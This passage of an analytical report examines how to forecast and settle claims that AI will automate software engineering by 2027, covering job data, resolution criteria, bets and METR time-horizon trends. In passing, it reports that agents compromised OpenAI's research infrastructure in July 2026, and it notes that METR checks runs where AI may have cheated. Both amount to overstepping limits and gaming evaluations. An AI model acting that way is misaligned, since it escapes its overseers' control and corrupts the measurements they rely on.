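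Reports from New York City and Australia describe a similar problem for newcomers. *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) uses job postings to describe a very bad market for recent computer science graduates in New York City. The Australian computing profession's magazine ran an article titled *Why developer jobs are growing and nobody can get hired* (2026).

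The Associated Press calculated an unemployment rate of about 7.1% for recent US graduates in computer science and computer engineering. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) write in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* that graduates in philosophy and art history now have higher employment rates.

Job listings measure attempts to hire, and a company may advertise a job that it never fills, or the same job several times. Employment figures include everyone already in a post, so they change more slowly. Listings can therefore rise while the number of young developers in work keeps falling, especially if the new listings require ten years' experience.

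Comparisons over several years depend heavily on where they start. A four-year comparison published in December 2026 probably starts in or near 2022, when software companies were hiring at an exceptional rate. Suppose there were 100 job advertisements in 2019, 200 at the peak and 146 today. A writer could truthfully report either a 27% fall since the peak or a 46% rise since 2019.

Graduate unemployment also depends on how many people graduate. Suppose 98,000 people finish computing degrees one year and 95,000 of them find work, leaving 3% unemployed. If 102,000 finish some years later and 95,000 again find work, unemployment is 7%, even though employers hired the same number of people. Hollingsworth and Forster attribute the 7.1% unemployment rate partly to the huge number of students who enrolled during the coding boom.

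A count of jobs or advertisements doesn't show why the number changed. Researchers can get closer to the cause by comparing young developers with older ones at the same companies, and with young people in jobs where AI is of little use. If high interest rates were the whole explanation, companies would probably cut back on both young accountants and young programmers. This comparison isn't conclusive, because companies that had hired too many programmers would also cut back on programmers in particular, and would probably start with beginners.

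Employers would be unlikely to bid up senior programmers' pay if AI could do their work just as well for less. The rise in senior pay therefore counts against the idea that AI has already fully automated software work across the economy, though it doesn't rule out parity.

### Why jobs can fall without automation and rise despite it

Software postings on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022, according to Hollingsworth and Forster, months before ChatGPT came out and about three years before Claude Code. AI can't have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. Many software companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, when shopping, schooling and office work moved online. Many also depend on cheap finance because they lose money for years before they make a profit, and they hired less after the US central bank raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to above 5%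 by the middle of 2023.

AI can also reduce hiring before it can do the work. A manager who expects agents to replace junior programmers in 2028 may decide not to train any in 2027. Another may cut staff to pay for AI chips. In both cases there would be fewer programming jobs because of AI, but the drop would not be evidence that AI can do the work.

The number of programming jobs can rise because programmers become more productive. Software then gets cheaper, and customers order more of it. If demand grows faster than productivity, the number of jobs rises. Suppose 100 programmers complete 100 projects a year, and AI then doubles what each can do. Those 100 projects would need only 50 programmers. If lower prices raise demand to 150 projects, 75 programmers will have work, and if demand reaches 300 projects, 150 will.

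As AI automates more programming, demand for software must grow more to keep the number of programming jobs steady. If AI made programmers 20 times as productive, customers would have to order 20 times as much software. If AI could do everything, extra demand would create no programming jobs. Employment is therefore a poor measure of partial automation but a better one of nearly complete automation, provided companies have had time to adopt it.

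The number of programming jobs may not have had time to reflect automation by the end of 2027. Even if an AI company automated all its software work that autumn and dismissed 5,000 engineers at once, they would make up about a third of one per cent of the more than 1.5 million software developers in the United States, far too few to notice in national figures.

### How late the official figures arrive

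The US Bureau of Labor Statistics normally publishes its monthly jobs report early the following month, so figures for December 2027 should appear in January 2028. But its survey of employers sorts jobs by industry, counting a programmer at a bank under banking and a receptionist at a software firm under software. The bureau later corrects these figures against near-complete tax records, and the correction for December 2027 should come out in early 2029.

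The monthly US household survey asks people their occupation, but it covers only about 60,000 households. Roughly one American worker in a hundred is a software developer, so an estimate for developers under 25 is probably based on a few dozen people. A 10% drop in that estimate from one month to the next could easily be chance.

A larger survey gives much better figures for each occupation, but the bureau publishes its estimates for each May about a year later. Each estimate also combines answers gathered over three years, which blurs sudden changes. The first estimate for a month after the deadline, May 2028, is due around spring 2029, and some of its answers will date from before the deadline.

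Job sites and payroll companies publish data much sooner, but their data cover only their own customers. New kinds of work are hard to classify in all of these sources. Hollingsworth and Forster interviewed a computer science graduate whose first job was promoting the use of AI at a civil engineering firm. Whether he counts as a programmer depends on how someone classifies his job title. Such jobs will probably become more common.

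### What each measure could settle by the end of 2027

The share of code can settle the weakest kind of forecast, that AI will write most of the code at a particular company. According to Anthropic's own figures, this has already happened there. Other companies could settle it by publishing their share and how they counted it. Even a share of 100% can't establish that a company has an Automated Coder, but a low share would be strong evidence that it doesn't. If engineers at the leading AI company were still writing a third of its merged code by hand in December 2027, it would be hard to believe that the company would rather lose all those engineers than lose its AI.

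Employment figures can settle forecasts about employment. For example, a prediction that a named company will have half as many developers can be checked once the company publishes its headcount a few months into 2028. Steady employment can't show that a forecast about AI's capabilities was wrong, because adoption lags behind capability. A steep fall could be evidence that such a forecast was right, but only if the fall included experienced developers, companies were producing more software than before, and there was no recession to explain it. The 20% fall in employment among young developers doesn't meet that standard, because demand for senior developers is growing.

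## How should the forecast be worded so that it can be settled?

People judged Amodei's forecast differently because he never specified whose code he meant or how to count it. Forecasters can avoid such disputes by agreeing on resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true, before anyone knows the outcome. Forecasting platforms, where members of the public put probabilities on future events, have had a lot of practice writing these criteria. One platform, Metaculus, has a useful set of rules in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*.

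### The clairvoyance test

Metaculus tells authors to imagine giving their question to a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future. The clairvoyant should be able to answer without asking what the author meant, a test Metaculus credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails because governments now seldom declare war and talk of "police actions" or "special military operations" instead. "Will AI automate software engineering by the end of 2027?" also fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask which engineers the author meant, how much of their work AI had to do, and how well.

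The Automated Coder fails for a different reason. Its definition depends on a choice that no company is likely to face, so a clairvoyant who sees only what will happen can't say what the company would have chosen. A forecaster would have to name an observable substitute, such as the result of a trial.

When a question fails the test, Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrower ones. Instead of asking whether the United States will decline as a world power, an author could ask whether it will lose first place in national output, and whether its public debt will pass 200% of GDP.

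A question that passes the test can still be impossible to settle, because the people settling it, unlike a clairvoyant, have limited evidence. Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that AI companies' own employees could judge parts of Anthropic's forecast fairly easily, but that people relying on public evidence might have to wait if the companies kept their strongest models to themselves. An author therefore has to specify the sources of evidence as well as define the terms.

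### What the wording has to fix

"An AI system" could mean one model working alone or a thousand copies with tools and a program that coordinates them. The forecaster must also choose between internal and public models.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. In spring 2026 Greenblatt expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people years or even decades, as long as the results were easy and cheap to check and the work needed few new ideas. A company that could choose its own tasks would pick ones like these, and the answer could be Yes while AI still struggled with ordinary work. *Best practices for question writing* lists such "trivial pathways" among the common faults of forecasting questions. Defining a population of tasks and drawing from it at random would fix this.

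Someone must then decide which results are good enough. Automated tests are quick and reusable, but METR (2025) points out that they can't easily measure qualities such as how good the documentation is. Human reviewers can judge these, though they are slower and sometimes disagree. A required success rate also means little without a limit on human help, since an AI might complete 90% of its tasks only because an engineer steps in twice a day.

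Limits on cost and time can also determine whether the forecast counts as correct. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, software engineering benchmarks often stop the AI once it has spent $1 to $10 on a task, even if a person would need weeks to do it. AI then fails at tasks it could do for a price any employer would pay. But with no limit, a company could spend a million dollars on a week's work and claim success.

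Moderators who use Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* check whether a question's author wants to predict what a particular source will report, or the truth, with the source only as a convenient guide. The report and the truth can differ. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never gave it, so the official answer was No. Vague terms cause as much trouble. In a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat, the two sides could not tell by the end of 2021 what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" covered, and an arbiter had to decide.

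Metaculus also warns against questions that depend on a person or group saying particular words, because people under pressure tend to choose vague ones. "OpenAI announces that it has automated coding" would therefore be a poor criterion. Metaculus makes an exception for formal terms. On Manifold, where people trade forecasts for play money, the question *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* relies on OpenAI's reports about a threshold the company has defined in writing. That is better than relying on a press release, though OpenAI still decides when to report.

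Dates need the same care. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* is based on a prediction by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI, about what AI will not be able to do "in 2029". The question's author couldn't tell whether this meant the start or the end of the year, so he picked the end. Metaculus also asks for a time zone, and distinguishes the date when forecasting closes from the date when the answer should be known. If a question is settled right at its deadline, evidence that takes months to appear can't be counted.

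*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) deals with most of this in about a page. The economist Benjamin Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill and three others bet on whether inflation-adjusted US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. They named the exact government data series. Only growth above the previous peak counts, which excludes rebounds from recessions. If a first estimate falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions don't change the result. They also agreed not to count AI systems as part of the population. If the government drops the series, an arbiter decides, but the parties have not yet chosen one, and agreeing on one will be harder once they are in dispute.

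No author foresees everything, so someone will eventually have to interpret the rules. *Systematizing Epistemics* proposes that intent should guide the verdict when the wording is ambiguous, which is easier if the author has written the intent down. In Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #9*, about when employers will stop hiring people as software engineers, the author explained that he did not care whether the job title survived or whether a few small firms carried on as before.

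Changing a question's rules after people have started betting is risky. Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* was originally going to resolve No if a person could still do any economically valuable coding task that AI could not. In April 2025 its creator decided that Yes would require AI to be able to replace any human developer in all technical work, including designing and monitoring systems but excluding AI research. One participant agreed with the decision but said that the original criteria had implied something else. Anyone who had already bought shares now held a bet on a different event. Metaculus strongly discourages such changes once forecasting opens.

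### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an internal goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 the company said it had succeeded. Whether it did depends on which description of the intern you use.

In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous" intern that could take on a few specific research problems "by itself". Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described it more loosely as a system to which you could delegate tasks that would take a person a few days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced success, described an AI that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that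 would take a skilled researcher a few days.

An agent can work "by itself" and still be "under human direction" if direction means that someone else chooses the problem, as it does for a human intern. But direction can also mean stepping in whenever the work goes wrong, and OpenAI's agents often needed that. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

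"Can carry out" doesn't imply any particular success rate either, so an AI that finished one three-day task in ten could satisfy OpenAI's wording. Two months later Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the complex code that serves models to users, where they failed three times out of four. These figures suggest that OpenAI missed its goal if the goal was an AI that usually completes several days' work alone, but the claim is believable if an AI that sometimes does so with a researcher's help was enough.

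FutureSearch gave a 43% chance that the announcement met a comparable but more strictly worded milestone, which required the system to be "autonomous". It cited "deep ambiguity" over whether OpenAI's system qualified, and lowered its estimate slightly because of that word. The company had already announced its result, so an estimate this close to 50% mostly reflects doubt about the wording. More information about the system would be useful only if the forecasters first agreed on how much help an autonomous system may receive.

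A direct comparison with human interns would have been easier to check. Earlier in 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the model GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. One employee's preference is weak evidence, but OpenAI could have given the same hundred tasks to interns and to agents, then asked its researchers to choose between the results without knowing which was which. Instead, OpenAI defined the goal, measured its own progress and announced the result. It described its measurements as preliminary, but the claim would have been much easier to assess if an outside judge had applied a fixed definition.

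### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

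Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins, and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if Marcus wins. At those odds, Brundage needed to be about 91% confident for the bet to be worthwhile (20,000 ÷ 22,000). The odds are much weaker evidence of what Marcus believes, because he would have accepted them even if he thought he had only a 10% chance of winning, and the terms include a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the outcome only decides who picks the charities. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

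The programming task is to "reliably construct bug-free code" more than 10,000 lines long from an ordinary-language description or a conversation with a non-expert user. Merely combining existing libraries doesn't count. Almost every part of this task leaves something for the judges to decide.

"Bug-free" is the worst part of the wording, because tests can reveal bugs but usually can't prove that none are left. Judges who took it literally would fail nearly every human team as well. The creator of the Manifold question based on the same task called the phrase "silly" and "untestable", and replaced it with "reasonably" bug-free code, which he judges himself. "Reliably" has no number attached, so it could mean eight programs out of ten or 99 out of 100. Nearly all modern software uses libraries, but the terms don't specify how much of a program the AI must write itself.

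The rules about cost are also unclear. Marcus and Brundage ask what is technically feasible at a modest cost "on a per-task basis", and suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. If "task" means the whole category, the money would pay for setting up a system that writes programs cheaply. If it means each program, people could spend ten person-weeks debugging the AI's work on each one. The terms require "little or no human involvement" for the books, screenplays and scientific discoveries, but the programming task has no such requirement.

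A result on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which AI rebuilds existing programs, shows how much the wording matters. Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. The program is long enough for the bet, and $251 is almost nothing by the bet's standards. But the AI was copying an existing program, which it may have seen in training, and passing the benchmark doesn't prove that the code has no bugs. Marcus could reasonably reject the result, and Brundage could reasonably reply that building a program to match a written description is no harder.

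The bet addresses these gaps with a panel of judges who have "broad discretion" and may take months to decide. They may also count a task that no system has attempted, if they think a system could have done it by the deadline. This protects Brundage from losing because nobody tried the task, but the judges must then estimate what a system would have done. The two men must still agree on the judges, and the terms don't say what happens if they can't.

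They handled the mathematics task better. It originally required AI to convert "arbitrary" proofs into a form that a computer can check. After a mathematician objected, they clarified that success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas would count. A similar note for the programming task, specifying how many programs to test and what counts as a serious bug, would remove most of the ambiguity. The programming task still might not decide the bet, because Brundage can win even if AI fails two tasks.

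### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

A forecast's conditions need resolution criteria too. In their November 2026 forecast, Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Three months earlier, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had admitted that the group had been unclear about this assumption. Its supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none. They decided that future forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

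The August and November conditions aren't quite the same. After agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. This made development slower than was technically feasible, but few people would call a two-week pause a substantial slowdown. Such slowdowns are also hard to measure. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing power used to train them fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Someone who looked only at Astra would have seen a dramatic slowdown, even though the total across all models barely fell.

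A usable condition might therefore define a slowdown as a law, government order or public agreement that cuts the total computing power the leading AI company uses for research by at least 30% for at least three months. It should also specify that events before the slowdown still count. Otherwise, a law passed in September could void a forecast that came true in June.

To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, weight each case by its probability. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 30%, and the event has a 60% chance of happening by the deadline without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one:

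0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 10% = 42% + 3% = 45%

With these figures, each increase of ten percentage points in the chance of a slowdown lowers the probability of the event by five points. If the chance of a slowdown were 50%, the probability of the event would be 35%.

The chance of a slowdown is hard to estimate, but it isn't negligible. On the weekend when OpenAI announced its research intern, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). FutureSearch estimated a 20% chance of a binding legal restriction by 2031. That figure can't be used directly in the calculation, because it covers several years after 2027 and excludes voluntary slowdowns.

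The calculation can also go wrong if readers confuse "if development goes as fast as possible" with "if nobody slows it down". These conditions differ because people are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing alarmingly fast. Imagine 100 possible futures, half with fast progress and half with slow progress. If nobody slowed AI down in any of them, the event would happen in 45 of the fast futures and 15 of the slow ones, or 60% in total. Now suppose that people slow AI down in 25 of the fast futures but only 5 of the slow ones. That leaves 25 fast futures, where the event happens 90% of the time, and 45 slow ones, where it happens 30% of the time, so it happens in 36 of the remaining 70, or 51%. The formula needs this 51%, which makes the unconditional probability about 39% instead of 45%. A forecaster who assumes that AI goes as fast as it can has given the 60%, so readers who put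 that number into the formula may get an answer that is too high.

### A complete question

The version below rewords "AI will automate software engineering by the end of 2027" so that people could settle it. Another author could reasonably choose different numbers from the ones in it.

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Title | Will an AI system complete 80% of a random sample of week-long software engineering tasks without human help, using a system finished by the end of 2027? |
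| System | Any AI system counts, whether or not its developer sells it. It may include tools and many copies of a model. Each developer may enter one system. |
| Deadline | By 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027, the developer gives the evaluator a digital fingerprint of the system (a short code that changes if anyone alters the files). The developer may not change the system afterwards. |
| Tasks | The evaluator draws tasks at random from all the software work that 20 named companies assign to their engineers in January and February 2028. At least 15 of the companies must not develop AI models. The evaluator keeps the first 200 tasks that would take an engineer who knows the code 30 to 50 working hours without AI, by the median estimate of three engineers. |
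| Human help | The system receives the same request, code and documents as the engineer. The person who made the request may answer up to five questions about what they want. Nobody gives any other help. |
| Cost and speed | The system may use up to $4,000 of computing per task at market prices, including failed attempts, and must deliver within seven days. |
| Success | The result passes the company's automated tests. Three engineers then review it without knowing whether a person or an AI produced it, and at least two would accept it with no more than an hour of changes. |
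| Threshold | The answer is Yes if any system completes at least 160 of the 200 tasks in a single run of the test. |
| Evaluator | An organisation with no financial ties to the developers runs the test and publishes the results by 30 June 2028. The author names it, and a substitute, before forecasting opens. |
| No published result | Three judges, also named in advance, decide from the available evidence whether any system finished by the deadline would have passed. Unless two of them agree on Yes or No, the question is void. |
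| Conditions | None. The question stands even if governments or companies slow AI development. |
| Purpose | The author wants to know whether AI can do ordinary professional software tasks without a person steering it. The evaluator settles unforeseen cases with this in mind. |

Drawing the tasks after the deadline ensures that no system has seen them in training. The companies' engineers do the same tasks as usual, so the reviewers can assess both sets of results together. The reviewers might still recognise an AI's style, but their verdicts on the human work provide a comparison. An AI with 80% of its work accepted is close to the human standard if the reviewers accept only 85% of the engineers' work, but it fails 20 times as often as people do if they accept 99%.

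The cost limit is roughly what an employer spends on a week of an engineer's work at $200,000 a year. Opus 4.7's run on the biology toolkit would have met both limits easily. Another MirrorCode run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days, so it would have met the cost limit but not the time limit.

Luck can still affect the result with a sample of 200 tasks. A system whose true success rate is 75% would have about a 6% chance of reaching 160, and one whose true rate is 85% would have about a 98% chance. If developers could enter as often as they liked, a weaker system might eventually pass, so each developer may enter only one system and run the test once.

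Computing for the test could cost up to $800,000 per system, and the reviewers' pay would be extra. Metaculus usually rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle, so a platform could use this one only if someone else paid for the test. A developer might also refuse to enter its best system, to protect its secrets or to avoid new regulation. The judges would then have to rely on whatever the company had published.

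Even a clear Yes would leave out much of what people mean by automating software engineering. A person still decides which tasks are worth doing and remains responsible for the results. Longer projects would also succeed less often than single tasks. If a project needs five such tasks in a row and each has an independent 80% chance of success, all five succeed only 33% of the time. A review in spring 2028 would also miss faults that appear only later.

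The question also can't settle the AI Futures Project's forecasts, because those are about the leading AI company and most of these tasks come from ordinary firms. A Yes would not mean that those firms could dismiss their engineers, because they would need people to check all of the AI's work if they couldn't tell in advance which fifth of the tasks it would get wrong.

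## What does the length of the tasks AI can finish imply?

The last section ended by asking whether AI would succeed at 80% of tasks of a fixed length, about a week of an engineer's time. METR instead fixes the success rate, usually at 50% or 80%, and calculates how long tasks can get before an AI's success falls to that rate. This length is the AI's time horizon. Horizons have grown exponentially for years, and many forecasts for 2027 extend that growth.

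### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure the length of a task, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish the task as fast as they can. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the usual number of attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR lacked valid times, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

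The AI then attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results. METR's staff review any runs in which the AI may have cheated. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve, which predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. Stronger models have a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), which is 1 at a 50% chance and 4 at an 80% chance. Under this formula, doubling t always divides the odds by the same number.

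METR's first figures for GPT-5, relayed to other forecasters in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), were a 50% success rate on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% on tasks of 25 minutes. Going from 25 minutes to 137 takes about two and a half doublings and lowers the odds of success from 4:1 to 1:1, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.76. The same factor gives the success rate at other task lengths.

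| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 4 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 1.96 | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.36 | 26% |
| 40 hours | 0.10 | 9% |

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and the AI is usually several times faster at the tasks it completes. Its chance of success varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found much the same across 26 AIs. All of an AI's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas the simple curve predicts about 60%. Running the AI again after a failure therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had a 50% chance of success.

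METR's human times come from contractors who are new to each project, so a task that takes them a week might take the company's own engineer much less time. Each task also has to be a single piece of work, so METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### From minutes to a working week

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, describes a task set expanded from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

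On the new tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 165 on the old tasks. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days, compared with 109. Over the whole period since 2019, it was still 196 days. Most of the apparent acceleration between the old and new results came from the choice of tasks. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although neither model had changed.

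The new set also soon became too easy to measure the models precisely. In January METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a twelvefold rise takes about 13 months, the time now left before the deadline.

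Such wide intervals are expected when an AI can do nearly everything in the test, because the 50% point depends on a handful of very long tasks, and one more success or failure can move it by hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This most naturally means a 50% horizon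 of about 40 hours, but that is a round number, and given the intervals in spring, an error of a factor of two in either direction would not be surprising.

### Extending the line to the end of 2027

Extrapolating the trend means dividing the time that remains by the doubling time, then doubling the horizon that many times. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would double 3.6 times in thirteen months. That is about a 12-fold increase, from 40 hours to about 490, or 12 working weeks. The table shows the same calculation with the doubling times from METR's January revision.

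| Doubling time | Basis | Rise in 13 months | 50% horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024, January revision | 22 times | 870 hours (22 weeks) |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 12 times | 490 hours (12 weeks) |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, January revision | 8 times | 320 hours (8 weeks) |
| 196 days | Models since 2019, January revision | 4 times | 160 hours (4 weeks) |

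*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, gives a specific argument for slower growth. It estimates that the length of tasks AI can finish has recently grown about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from about threefold a year before 2024. It attributes the difference to reinforcement learning and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing. The reasoning is sound but not conclusive. A company can raise reinforcement learning from 1% to 30% of its computing very quickly, but after that, reinforcement learning can only grow about as fast as total computing. The slowdown has not yet appeared in METR's figures, though the period the prediction covers does not end for another year.

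METR fits an exponential because it has seen no sign of growth levelling off. But it points out that a curve that later flattens looks exponential at the start, so the fit is little help in predicting when growth will slow.

At 80% success the horizons are much shorter. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6, METR's first estimates in February were 14.5 hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%, a ratio of about 14. If the ratio today is between these two, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of roughly 3 to 7 hours. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so the same twelvefold rise would give an 80% horizon of about 35 to 90 hours at the end of 2027. The slowest rate in the table would give 12 to 30 hours.

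The question in the last section required 80% success on tasks of 30 to 50 hours. Extrapolating at the current rate roughly meets that threshold, and extrapolating at the slowest rate falls short. But the tasks in that question came from ordinary companies and were messier than METR's, so a Yes is less likely than the extrapolation alone implies.

### How long a horizon does an Automated Coder need?

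The AI Futures Project reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His estimate is for 80% success. The 490 hours above is a different measure, and comparing the two gives a date at least nine months too early.

A working year is about 2,000 hours. Starting from 3 to 7 hours, the 80% horizon has to double eight or nine times to reach that length. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes until between spring and autumn 2029. To reach it by the end of 2027, the horizon would have to double every six or seven weeks. By this arithmetic, Kokotajlo's revision brought the date forward by about six months, because dividing the requirement by three removes a little over one and a half doublings.

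His own median for the Automated Coder in April was mid-2028, earlier than a straight extrapolation gives, because he expects the doublings to speed up. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research gives the main reason. If an AI is general enough to notice its mistakes and recover from them, it can handle a longer task by doing this more times. No task is then so long that the AI must fail, so its horizon is infinite. A horizon can't grow from hours to infinity in a finite time if its doubling time stays constant.

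Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 50% horizon at the end of 2027 is then about 760 hours instead of 490. The 80% horizon reaches a working year in the second half of 2028, up to a year sooner than without the speedup, and every horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. So shrinking doubling times make a large difference to forecasts for 2028 and 2029, but a fairly small one to a forecast for 2027 unless they shrink by much more than 10% each time.

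It is also unclear whether one year, or any finite task length, is the right requirement. It could well be lower, because managers and engineers at AI companies split large projects into pieces, and nobody works alone on a single task for a year. An AI that could split projects into two-week pieces and do every piece might be enough.

The reasons for a higher number, or for no number at all, come from what METR's tasks leave out. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that its performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. An AI could therefore have a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks and still need an engineer to work out what a colleague's two-line request means.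 The company would then still rather keep its engineers, so it would not have an Automated Coder. One impressive model could move Kokotajlo's estimate by a factor of three, which suggests that there is little evidence on either side.

### How much depends on the statistics?

METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 by replacing the straight line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data, using METR's data on 228 tasks. The spline better predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting.

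The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes three. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph. The new estimates differ most from the old ones for models of the GPT-4 era and are nearly the same for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

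Their result casts more doubt on forecasts than on past measurements. The tasks they analysed took people at most about 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer ones should follow the same line. The extrapolation above runs from 40 hours to 490, entirely outside that range. Suppose that tasks of 100 hours and 1,000 hours are about equally hard for AI, because both mainly require it to keep catching its own mistakes. A small improvement would then raise the horizon from 100 hours to 1,000 within months. If instead most tasks longer than a month depend on a few early decisions that AI makes badly, the horizon could stall at a month while the models kept improving in other ways. Results on METR's longer tasks should eventually show which is closer to the truth, but paying several people to spend three months each on the same task is very expensive.

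The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post by ErnestScribbler (2026) on the forum LessWrong, tested how much this matters by letting the times vary instead of treating them as exact. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons were much less stable. If the times for all the tasks shared an error as large as the typical difference between one person and another, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3.

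An error that multiplies every human time by the same number doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. But it does change the date on which AI reaches any given horizon, which matters for a forecast with a deadline. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so that date shifts by more than four months in either direction. The 490 hours could be anything from about 210 to 1,130, even if the growth rate lasts.

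METR bases its human task times only on successful attempts, which lowers its horizons, though the usual complaint is that they are too high. People who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished, so the true human times are longer than the recorded ones. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler also notes that the public data can't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and recent models have longer horizons and faster growth than METR reports.

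### Is 50% or 80% good enough?

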